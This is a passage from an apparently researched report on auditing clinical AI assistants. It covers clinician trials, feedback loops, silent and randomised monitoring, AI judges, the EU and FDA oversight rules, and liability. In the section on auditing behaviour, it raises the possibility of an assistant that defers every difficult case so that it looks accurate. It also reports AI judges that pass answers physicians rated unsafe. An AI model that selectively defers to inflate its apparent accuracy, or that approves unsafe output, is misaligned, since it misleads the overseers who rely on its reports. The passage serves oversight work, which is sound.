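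In response to the AI, the workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. They said after 95% of visits that it had helped them provide better care. But the doctors who had treated the patients saw almost no improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans and in about 63% of the revised ones. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell from 38% to 36%, while useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

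Doctors from a university and a teaching hospital also rated the plans for 59 patients, using the written notes. Their ratings show how two sets of doctors judged the same plans, but they do not describe typical patients, because the researchers picked patients whose treating doctor had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently.

| Who rated the 59 pairs of plans | Original plans with an error | Change after the AI's comments |
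|---|---|---|
| Doctors who read the notes | 63% | −16 points |
| Doctors who had treated the patients | 93% | −4 points |

The second change could easily be due to chance. When asked which plan would do less harm, the note readers chose the revised plan for about 38% of patients and the original for 13%. The treating doctors chose the revised plan for about 34% and the original for 41%.

The study doesn't establish that the note readers were wrong. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI had led workers to change the plan. The note readers were more highly trained and may have seen a long-term danger that the treating doctors underrated. The treating doctors had met the patients and may have judged that more aggressive treatment would not succeed or would not help with the problem the patients had come in for. The study does establish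 that people rating notes can find a clear benefit where doctors who know the patients see little. Korom and colleagues based their reported error reductions on ratings of notes alone.

After the AI's comments, workers added 27 laboratory tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and each set found one case. They also dropped 31 malaria tests. Thirty would have been negative, so dropping them was a saving, but one would have been positive. In that case, the AI had advised confirming a positive result before treating, but the worker removed the test and kept the drug. Overall, the AI did not significantly improve the match between treatments and test results.

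### Which recommendations the workers followed

The model made 3.8 recommendations for change per patient, and workers followed about a third of them. Abaluck and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, classify whether each one would bring the plan closer to the treating doctor's or move it further away. Dividing the number that workers followed by the number they received gives these rates:

| Recommendation about | Followed if it moved the plan closer | Followed if it moved the plan away |
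|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| **All** | 37% | 34% |

Overall, the workers accepted good recommendations only slightly more often than bad ones. The bottom row slightly understates their judgement, because most recommendations about history and examination were good and workers seldom followed any of that kind. They did noticeably better with prescriptions, but still accepted a third of the prescribing changes that moved them away from the doctor's choices. With laboratory tests, they could hardly tell good recommendations from bad ones.

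"Good" here means only that the doctor agreed, which has the same weakness as any answer key based on expert opinion.

Workers reported an AI error in 0.5% of visits, but at the end of the study more than half of them said the AI sometimes made errors. They had to explain each report in writing, and the researchers suspect that this discouraged them from reporting. A hospital that requires a written reason for every override should expect the same reluctance, and should not take a low number of overrides as a sign that the advice is good.

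The AI also had only the health worker's notes to work from. When the researchers gave it the doctor's description of the patient instead, its test recommendations improved. It still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the doctor's, so missing facts were only part of the problem.

### What the second examination cannot reveal

The study compared two plans by the health worker, but the patient got the doctor's treatment instead, so the outcomes of both plans are counterfactual. A laboratory test can show that a patient had malaria, but the doctor could only estimate the harm that a plan would have done. That estimate has the same standing as the experts' opinions about cardiac arrest patients whose life support had ended. The workers also knew that nobody would act on their plans, which may have made them more willing to accept a suggestion.

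The design would still suit irreversible decisions well. One surgeon could examine an injured leg, write a plan, read the assistant's advice and revise the plan. A second surgeon, who had seen neither the plans nor the advice, would examine the leg and decide on the treatment, so no patient would lose a leg because of the AI. The hospital would learn how often the advice changed the plan from saving the leg to amputating it, and whether the second surgeon agreed. It would not learn which amputated legs would have survived. In urgent cases, there may also be no time for two examinations.

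### Trials with sicker patients

Outcomes are easier to study where bad ones are common. NR Times' *AI tool improves stroke care and outcomes, study finds* describes a trial in 77 Chinese hospitals of a system that classifies the cause of a stroke from brain images and recommends evidence-based treatment. The 11,054 patients at hospitals with the system had fewer new vascular events, such as another stroke, than the 10,549 at hospitals without it. Such a system can help by reminding doctors of treatments already supported by good evidence, without having to work out anything new about what a different treatment would have done.

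An older trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), involved 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. The software warned physicians when a patient's heart tracing suggested a high risk of death. The warnings reduced deaths, which was the trial's main goal. A forecast of death can save lives if doctors respond by doing more for the patient. When a patient is in a coma, doctors may respond to a similar forecast by ending treatment, so this trial is no evidence that such forecasts are safe for coma patients.

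There is less evidence of this kind from intensive care, where clinicians make many irreversible decisions. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (2026), a review of randomised trials, describes the clinical impact of these systems as uncertain because most studies develop models without testing them on current patients.

### From primary care to life support

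The results from Kenya provide little evidence about how safe an assistant would be for irreversible decisions. Agweyu and colleagues excluded patients who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral. Most of the others would recover whatever the officer did, and those who did not could come back. Six patients died during the study. Reviewers linked no serious event to the AI among the 4,693 patients in the AI group, but that is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 1,600.

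The findings about clinicians are more likely to carry over. Officers and health workers were selective about much of the advice, but not enough to make bad advice harmless. Surgeons and intensive care doctors have far more training and may do better, but neither study shows how much better.

Researchers could also test AI forecasts for coma patients in a trial by choosing at random which patients' doctors see the forecast. In the earlier example, recoveries fell from 80 in 200 patients to 60 in 200 after a hospital began to act on such forecasts, while the model's ranking improved. A trial would compare the recovery rates, 40% and 30%, rather than the model's ranking. With about 350 patients in each group and long enough follow-up, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the harm.

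The trial would detect this only if doctors without the forecast kept treating the patients it marks as hopeless. If they already withdrew life support from the same patients, 30% would recover in both groups. The trial would show no harm from the forecast, and the 20 patients in every 200 who could have recovered would die in both groups.

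## Auditing an assistant after it is in use

A trial tests one version of an assistant for a limited time. Afterwards the developer updates the software, the mix of patients changes and clinicians get used to the advice, so a hospital has to keep monitoring the assistant. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI health tools registered with the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, in which only 9% of the tools included a plan for monitoring after release.

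### When a useful warning looks like a false alarm

Suppose an assistant flags 100 patients as likely to go into septic shock, and 40 of them would do so without early treatment. Doctors respond to the warnings with fluids and a steroid, which prevent half of these cases. Only 20 flagged patients go into shock, so the share of warnings that come true falls from 40% to 20%. As with the preventive heart drugs described earlier, because the warnings worked, the assistant seems to have overestimated the risk.

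Retraining on the new records makes things worse because the model learns that such patients have a 20% risk. If it warns only above 30%, the warnings stop, doctors no longer treat early, and the number of patients who go into shock returns to 40.

In 2023, Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of feedback with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. Using one model can also make the data less reliable for training another. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when a model for kidney injury was already in use. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health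 Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients the predictions affected.

The problem has already come up in Scotland, where family doctors can see a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of the score. Doctors may act on scores from the third version, and their actions would change the records that developers use for the fourth.

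Retraining can also reinforce a hopeless forecast, as in the earlier coma example. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. If a model gives patients a 9% chance of survival and doctors withhold ECMO from them, the retrained model gives such patients a 0% chance. The hospital would not find out if ECMO later improved enough to save them.

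One remedy is for the assistant to forecast the risk under each treatment. For the flagged patients, it might forecast a 40% risk of shock without early treatment and a 20% risk with it. The hospital then compares each patient's outcome with the forecast for the treatment that patient received, so 20 cases of shock among 100 treated patients no longer look like a mistake.

A hospital can keep a running total of these comparisons, known as a CUSUM chart. With a forecast of 20%, a patient who goes into shock adds 0.8 to the total and one who does not subtracts 0.2. The total stays near zero if the forecasts are right and climbs steadily if the risks are higher than stated. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of chart on a simulated model that predicted unplanned returns to hospital.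 Charts that ignored the effect of treatment were the fastest to detect some changes and among the slowest to detect others. The most reliable charts compared outcomes with the forecast for the treatment given, and looked for overconfident forecasts in each group of patients.

Randomly assigning the treatment sped up detection of changes affecting the less common treatment but slowed detection of changes affecting the usual one. Without random assignment, however, the charts depend on the assumption that there is no unmeasured confounding.

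### Running the assistant silently

Before release, a hospital can run the assistant on current patients without showing anyone its output. Because the assistant's warnings then can't change treatment, the hospital has no feedback to correct for.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test of a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney and predicts which of them will need surgery. In the original data, the model ranked a kidney that needed surgery above one that did not 90% of the time. On new patients the figure was 50%, no better than chance, and at its working threshold the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery. Without the silent trial, surgeons would have seen those predictions. The main cause was the format of the image files. Converting them raised the figure to about 85%, and a retrained version reached about 91% in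 a second silent period.

The team counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons eventually operated on it. If some of those operations were unnecessary, a model that predicted them would still score well. So although silent running catches technical failures and changes in the patient population, it can test a treatment recommendation only against what clinicians chose. It also cannot show how clinicians will react to the advice.

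A silent period, in which the assistant runs but clinicians don't see its advice, measures how often they already do what it would have advised. Nobody can collect this baseline later. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system that requires a silent period before clinicians see any model's output. Hospitals run these periods differently, and a 2026 review cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found no formal guidance on them.

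### Showing the advice at random

After release, a hospital can randomize whether the clinician sees the advice for each patient. The software produces and stores the advice either way. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the hospital can then estimate how the advice changes the number of errors, even though nobody can count the errors themselves.

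Here are invented results for two groups of 100 injured legs.

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon tries to save the leg and it survives | 50 | 45 |
| Surgeon tries to save the leg and fails | 20 | 15 |
| Surgeon amputates at once | 30 | 40 |

Let L be the number of legs in each group that would survive if surgeons tried to save them all. Random assignment makes L the same in both groups, apart from chance. Surgeons who did not see the advice amputated L − 50 legs that could have survived, and surgeons who saw it amputated L − 45. L could be anything from 50 to 80, but the difference between the groups is always 5. The advice therefore led to the loss of five legs that could have survived and prevented five failed attempts.

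Both groups have the same total number of errors, but some errors are worse than others. On the earlier scale, where a saved leg is worth 100, an early amputation 70 and a late one 60, showing the advice lowers the average result from 83 to 82.

The method assumes that the advice affects patients only through the choice between amputating and trying to save the leg. It fails if a surgeon who has read a pessimistic forecast also tries less hard. Surgeons may also remember what they learned from the advice and apply it to patients for whom it is hidden, which makes the effect of the advice look smaller than it is.

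Ben-Michael and colleagues used the method in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided in 1,891 cases whether to require cash bail, and saw an algorithm's recommendation in about half of them. Seeing it made the judge agree with the algorithm 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not noticeably change the judge's error rate. Following the algorithm every time would have been worse, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

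Hospitals have so far used random display mostly for less drastic decisions:

- *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* describes 76 kidney transplant patients whose doctors either could or could not see a forecast of transplant failure. About 40% of patients in each group reported discussing what to do if the kidney failed. Feedback suggested that doctors seldom used the tool, so the trial says little about the forecasts themselves.
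- *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* is the plan for a trial in 181 primary care practices. In practices without the alerts, the software records when an alert would have appeared, so researchers can compare flagged patients with flagged patients.
- Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues (2021), in *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*, describe quick randomised tests of alerts at NYU Langone in New York. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* reports that new wording for a flu vaccination alert made little difference. Technical changes prompted by that result then cut the alerts from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, without reducing vaccination orders.

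Software can do much of the auditing. *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* (Barnado, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert built at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that runs unseen in the record system and randomises eligible patients.

For a serious decision, a hospital could randomly show or hide the assistant's advice only for patients about whom the clinician is undecided. The clinician would first record a plan and say whether the other option would also be acceptable. The deferral rule that Gutman and colleagues use could help find such patients. The results would apply only to undecided cases, but advice is most likely to change what happens in those cases.

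### Comparing clinicians who differ in how readily they treat

Some audits need no random display because clinicians already make different decisions. Suppose surgeon A tries to save 80 of 100 injured legs, and 64 survive. Surgeon B tries to save 60 of 100, and 54 survive. If the duty rota assigns patients to surgeons, the two groups of patients should be alike. Provided that A would try to save every leg that B would, A's 20 extra attempts saved 10 extra legs, so about half of the legs on which they differ can survive.

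The hospital can compare this figure with the assistant's forecasts. Suppose the forecasts add up to 58 surviving legs among A's attempts and 54 among B's. They imply that only 4 of the 20 disputed legs would survive, but 10 did. The forecasts were too low for legs that B would have amputated, which B's records alone could not have shown.

In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues used such differences to compare a model with human decision makers. The auditor starts with the 80 legs that A tried to save, since the hospital knows how all of them turned out, and removes the 20 that the assistant rates least likely to survive. That leaves 60, the same number that B tried to save. If 56 of these survived, compared with B's 54, the assistant helped to choose better than B did. But A had already amputated 20 legs, so the comparison tests the assistant combined with A's judgement, not the assistant alone.

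Ben-Michael and colleagues list several studies that make such comparisons, many about judges and bail. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less by chance, but hospitals tend to send the worst injuries to the most experienced surgeon. Surgeons also differ in how well they repair an artery. Either difference would make the results of A's extra attempts a poor guide to how B's patients would fare.

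### Blinded review and planted cases

Experts can also review a sample of past decisions. They should see what the clinician knew at the time, but not the assistant's advice or the outcome, and write down what they would have done. (The study in Nigeria went further by having the blinded doctor examine the patient.) This mainly assumes that expert opinion is a good substitute for the missing answer, but experts sometimes disagree. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists used the same guidelines and transcripts to judge which of an AI auditor's flags mattered, and they barely agreed. The auditor's accuracy depended on which urologist the researchers took as the standard.

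How cases are sampled matters as much as blinding. A hospital that reviews only complaints or flagged cases will miss errors that nobody noticed. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases and another of cases where the reviewers agree, since reviewers can make the same mistake. If experts find no serious errors in 300 random cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%.

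Expert review is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a second AI model, a "judge", to grade the first model's output. Overall agreement with physicians is a poor test of such a judge. If 5 replies in 100 are dangerous, a judge that approves all 100 agrees with physicians 95% of the time but misses every dangerous one. In one evaluation that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, judges asked to grade answers as pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of those that physicians had rated unsafe.

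Planted cases with known answers can expose such a weakness. In another cited study, researchers removed a fact from a clinical note and tested whether AI judges could tell the incomplete note from the complete one. Eight judge designs did little better than chance, though they were good at detecting added or altered facts. A hospital could test its assistant in the same way by removing the SSEP result from a comatose patient's record and checking whether the reply mentions that the result is missing.

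The hospital can rerun the same planted cases after every update. If the answers change, the software must have changed, because the cases are the same. The check works only if the cases still resemble current patients and the developer has not tuned the assistant to pass them. For irreversible decisions, using real cases with known outcomes also brings back the problem of selective labels.

### How many patients an audit needs

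Suppose 10% of patients die when clinicians decide without an assistant, and a hospital wants to know whether showing the advice has raised this to 12%. A common rule for the number of patients in each group is

16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average of the two death rates and d is the difference between them. Here p is 0.11 and d is 0.02, so the hospital needs 16 × 0.11 × 0.89 / 0.0004, or about 3,900 patients in each group.

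The 16 comes from allowing for chance variation. With n patients in each group, the difference between the two death rates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). A true difference d must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d², or roughly 16p(1 − p)/d².

A hospital that makes 50 amputation decisions a year would need more than 150 years to collect 7,800 patients. A hundred such hospitals pooling their results could do it in about 19 months, or somewhat longer to allow for differences between hospitals. These figures assume a two-point rise among all patients. If the rise occurs only among the one in ten whose treatment the advice changes, each group needs about 360,000 patients.

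In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) call effects too small to detect with the available cases "regions of indistinguishability". Their formula requires about 1,900 patients per group to detect a rise from 10% to 12%, but it doesn't allow for chance making the observed rise smaller than the real one, so a hospital that used it would miss a real rise of that size about half the time.

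### Auditing the behaviour itself

A single hospital can learn more from what the assistant and the clinicians did than from patient deaths. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) compares monitoring after release to hospitals' regular professional reviews of their clinicians.

Such an audit depends on a log that the software completes before the decision, so that nobody can adjust it once the outcome is known. The PACS-AI platform already stores the input, output, time, software version and clinician's response for every case. For an irreversible decision, the log should also contain:

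- the clinician's plan before seeing the advice
- the probability the assistant stated, and for which treatment
- the alternatives it mentioned, including waiting
- the reasons it gave for its advice or for deferring
- the final decision

Reviewers should sample both the cases the assistant answered and those it deferred. An assistant that defers every difficult case can look very accurate on the rest. It may also defer cases in which any expert would act at once, and the delay would not show up in a review of its recommendations alone.

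The same sample can show whether the assistant tends to express doubt when experts disagree. Suppose several blinded experts review 40 cases in which the assistant called one option clearly better and 40 in which it called the choice uncertain. If the experts disagree in 6 of the first set and 18 of the second, the assistant's doubt matches their disagreement. If they disagree in 12 of each, the assistant is calling choices uncertain without regard to the case. But experts can agree and be wrong, as they may have been about cardiac arrest patients, so an assistant that doubts a unanimous panel has not necessarily failed.

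Counting overrides is easy but uninformative. In this example, two wards each receive 200 pieces of advice, and blinded experts later rate 20 pieces in each ward as bad.

| | Bad advice refused | Good advice refused | All advice refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 10 of 20 | 10 of 180 | 10% |
| Ward B | 2 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 10% |

Suppose wards A and B each override 10% of the advice. Clinicians in ward A override half of the bad advice and about 6% of the good, while those in ward B override both kinds equally often, which is no better than choosing at random. A manager who set a target for the override rate would not see this difference and might push ward A to override less. The software should record overrides automatically rather than rely on clinicians to report them.

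This comparison needs far fewer cases than a comparison of deaths. By the same rule, distinguishing a refusal rate of 50% for bad advice from one of 10% for good advice takes 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.16, or 21 cases of each kind. If one piece of advice in ten is bad, reviewers would need about 210 decisions to find 21 cases of bad advice. A hospital with 50 amputation decisions a year would take about four years to reach that number, but a group of twelve such hospitals would take about four months.

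### When a hospital may randomise

Randomly hiding advice is easiest to justify when the assistant is new, because nobody yet knows whether the advice helps, and patients whose clinicians do not see it get the care they would have had anyway. It is harder to justify once there is good evidence of benefit. After the trial in which warnings based on heart tracings reduced deaths, a hospital with the same software could hardly hide the warnings from half of its doctors just to keep measuring their effect.

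Silent running raises a similar difficulty. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that withholding a prediction that doctors could act on complicates informed consent. A hospital can decide in advance when someone outside the clinical team will tell the doctors what the software has found, for instance if it detects a dangerous drug dose that nobody has noticed. The auditors would then have to analyse those patients separately.

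Hiding a forecast at random is very different from inventing one. Gower-Winter and Krempl's test assigns predictions by coin toss and checks whether outcomes differ depending on the prediction. That would reveal a self-fulfilling prophecy, but in intensive care it would mean telling doctors that randomly chosen patients had no hope. Gower-Winter and Krempl recognise that such tests can be unethical.

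Between these extremes, a hospital might randomly show or hide an honest forecast for coma patients, as long as doctors kept to the usual waiting period and an independent committee could stop the trial. Such studies are rare. Of 114 trials with available consent forms, *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* classed 62 as low risk and only 3 as high risk. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) also points to legal and practical obstacles to having a comparison group without the AI.

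Where clinicians have already made up their minds, or there are too few cases, a hospital can audit only the process. It cannot wait for a rise in deaths before acting, because it would probably never detect one. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend setting criteria in advance for withdrawing a software change. For amputation or life support, these could include a forecast with no stated basis, a missing test that the assistant failed to mention, or a ward that refuses bad advice no more often than good advice. The hospital should also check beforehand how the ward will work without the assistant, since switching it off may remove a warning that staff rely on.

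## What regulators and courts expect of the overseeing clinician

Hospitals largely decide for themselves how thoroughly to audit an assistant. Legislators rely more on the clinician who reads the advice, and assume the clinician can recognise and refuse a bad recommendation.

### The European duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" systems. Medical software is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Berz (2026) notes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that most diagnostic AI tools need such an assessment.

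Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

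Article 26 adds that whoever uses the system, such as a hospital, must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee it.

The experiments on clinicians suggest that they rarely accept wrong advice because they lack permission to refuse it. The surgeons who accepted 61% of the wrong overlays were free to reject all of them. Warning people that AI makes mistakes barely changed their error rate while the AI was on. A stop button suits a machine that acts by itself, such as a pump that sets its own dose, but an assistant's advice has already had its effect once the surgeon reads it, and an amputation based on that advice cannot be reversed.

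Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, point out that Article 14 gives little guidance on how to oversee a system in practice. They imagine a clinic that buys an accurate and fast assistant, tells its doctors to check the output instead of assessing patients themselves, and gives each doctor more patients because checking is quicker. The doctors would probably approve almost everything. They would still be the official overseers, so they could take the blame for errors caused by the developer or the clinic's workflow. Giorgetti and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person in this position.

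### When the European rules apply

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, but left Article 14 unchanged. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt as long as their design does not change significantly, so a hospital could still be using an assistant in 2030 that never had to meet Article 14. The exemption may discourage improvements, because a developer who redesigned an old assistant to show uncertainty more clearly might have to bring the whole system up to the new standard.

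The amendment also lets the European Commission limit some requirements, including those on oversight, where device law already protects patients equally well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which. Hospitals must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. This change may matter little for patients, since the doctors in Pakistan were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training.

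The Commission's proposed reform of device law could still remove medical devices from the high-risk rules, unless a later act brought specific requirements back, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Germany's TÜV association warned against this removal in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). The European Parliament is due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

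### Software that escapes American device rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless an exemption applies. In 2016 Congress exempted software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an EEG.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
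3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and its maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the recommendation.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. To meet the fourth condition, developers should describe in plain language which patients the software is for, what data and methods it uses, and how well it did in tests. The software should also point out missing or unexpected facts about the patient. The revision allows for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but most of the decisions discussed here have more than one appropriate option.

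Software for time-critical decisions remains a device. A clinician with minutes to act has no time to review the basis of a recommendation and is more likely to follow it automatically. A sepsis alarm therefore needs to meet device rules, and so does an assistant that reads an EEG tracing. But an assistant that works from typed test results and sets out the options for a patient on the fourth day of a coma could qualify for the exemption, because the doctors have days to decide. None of the four conditions concerns whether the decision can be undone. (Congress did allow the FDA to bring exempt software back under device rules if it finds that serious harm is likely.)

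### Reviewing advice that no outcome can confirm

A radiologist can review the basis of a diagnosis by looking at the part of the scan that the software marked. A surgeon cannot review advice to amputate this way, because it rests on a claim about what would happen to the leg if it were not amputated. The surgeon can check whether the assistant has the facts about this patient right, whether its evidence comes from trials or from past records, and whether those records include similar patients who were treated without amputation.

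Some descriptions would appear to meet the FDA's condition while omitting the main weakness of the advice. For example, a coma model might come with the summary "Trained on 2,000 patients. Of those it predicted would not recover, 98% did not." The doctor also needs to know how many of those patients died after doctors withdrew life support. If most of them did, the doctor can learn little from the 98% figure about who could have recovered. The developer should state that number and how those patients were labelled in the training data.

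The exemption also does not depend on whether clinicians actually review the advice, because its fourth condition concerns what the software makes possible and what its maker intends. In the simulated intensive care ward, doctors did not look at the explanations significantly more when the advice was dangerous. A clinician who records a plan before seeing the advice has made an independent judgement, though this cannot show whether the clinician's plan or the software's was better.

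### What mock juries decided

If a patient is harmed and sues, a court has to decide whether the clinician took proper care. In the November Axios story *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that few precedents show how AI affects such cases. The story is based mainly on an experiment with mock jurors that Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

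Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists, one who had missed a brain bleed and one who had missed a sign of disease in a patient's chest (lung cancer, according to the Axios story). The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, one of which did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, with or without information about how often the AI is wrong. Participants then answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

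| Brain bleed case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often it misses one | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% of participants sided with the patient's family when the AI had found the cancer. Fewer blamed the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. According to 2 Minute Medicine, some were shown a rate of 50%, meaning that half of the abnormalities the AI reports are false alarms.

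With about 260 people in each version, the gap between 56% and 73% is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the participants decided from a short description, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors, so real verdicts could differ a good deal.

The headline is also broader than the experiment. The radiologist was wrong in both cases, and the AI was right whenever the two disagreed. Doctors who rightly reject a false alarm do not appear, because their patients have nothing to sue over. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed (50%) than when the radiologist had contradicted a correct AI (73%). Neither case involved a doctor who harmed a patient by acting on an AI's false alarm, which would be a closer parallel to an unnecessary amputation.

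### Why a more accurate machine does not settle negligence

Berz argues that under English law, a doctor is not negligent merely for departing from the advice of a machine that is more accurate on average. The basic test comes from *Bolam* (1957), which protects a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) adds that the opinion must have a logical basis. Neither case makes doctors liable just because their decision turned out badly.

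A machine that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform this doctor, or may do worse for patients like this one. Berz also doubts that the law can oblige doctors to follow a recommendation they have no means of questioning. In Berz's view, a doctor should have to justify departing from the advice only under certain conditions:

- The software is lawful and suitable for this patient.
- A body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed it.
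- The doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation.

Even then, a doctor who departed from the advice would not automatically be negligent, but would need a reason based on the patient or on a known limit of the software. Unease alone would not justify declining to use an endorsed tool. Doctors can also be negligent by following advice. If the stakes are grave and the software gives no intelligible reason, Berz thinks a doctor may have to investigate further. On this view, a doctor given a forecast of no recovery with no stated basis would need to order more tests before anyone ended life support.

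The argument convincingly distinguishes average accuracy from accuracy in a particular case. The condition about understanding is harder to apply, because a doctor can find an explanation clear and still miss the error. Berz acknowledges that explanations sometimes overwhelm people. The article covers software that finds patterns in medical data, but not generative systems such as large language models. No court has yet adopted its framework.

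### Proving what would have happened

In English law, a patient who shows that a doctor was careless must also prove that the carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. In *Hotson* (1987), a hospital missed a boy's hip injury for five days. The trial judge found a 75% chance that the joint would have failed even with prompt treatment, and awarded a quarter of full damages for the lost 25% chance of saving it. The House of Lords overturned the award because the injury had probably already made the failure inevitable.

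Suppose doctors carelessly end life support for 100 patients who each have a 25% chance of recovery. About 25 would have recovered, but no family can prove that its own relative would probably have recovered. If the chance were 60%, every family could prove this, including the 40 or so whose relatives would not have recovered.

Some American states compensate patients for the lost chance itself, which fits these cases better. But the court must then estimate that chance, and in the earlier example of 100 coma patients, the records were compatible with anything from 10% to 70%.

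Berz describes a contraceptive pill case in which the court considered whether a doubling of risk could prove causation. In the surgical example, 10% of mild cases die with surgery and 5% without it. Of 10 deaths after surgery, at most 5 would have happened anyway, so surgery caused at least half. If surgery more than doubled the risk, it would have caused more than half of the deaths, so any one of them would more likely than not be due to surgery. This reasoning requires the true death rates. In the raw surgical records, the death rate also more than doubled with surgery, from 12% to 26%, although surgery lowered the death rate overall.

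### How fear of blame changes decisions

Suppose an assistant recommends immediate amputation, but the surgeon feels a warm foot and puts the chance of recovery at 40%. On the earlier scale, with a late amputation worth 60, waiting is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76 and amputating now is worth 70, so waiting is better for the patient.

Trying to save the leg against the AI's advice is legally riskier for the surgeon than amputating. In six out of ten such cases, the leg fails, the patient has a late amputation, and the records show that the AI recommended an earlier one. If the surgeon follows the advice, nobody can show that the leg would have survived, so a surgeon concerned only with avoiding lawsuits would amputate every time.

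When an AI reads a scan, following its advice usually means ordering another test. Bernstein told Axios that doctors may order too many tests, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. These harms are much smaller than the harm of an unnecessary amputation.

Fear of blame can also lead doctors to ignore good advice. Accepted practice is a strong defence under *Bolam*, so a doctor takes a legal risk by following a recommendation that improves on what colleagues do. Bettelheim also cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, so doctors who expect to be blamed for an AI's mistakes have a reason not to use it.

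The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to change who is liable when clinical AI harms patients. Its framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November 2026 the AMA also called for laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). Such a law could make the surgeon's problem worse if it protected only doctors who followed the advice. To be neutral, it would have to give equal protection to doctors who reasonably overrode the advice.

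### What a written record would change

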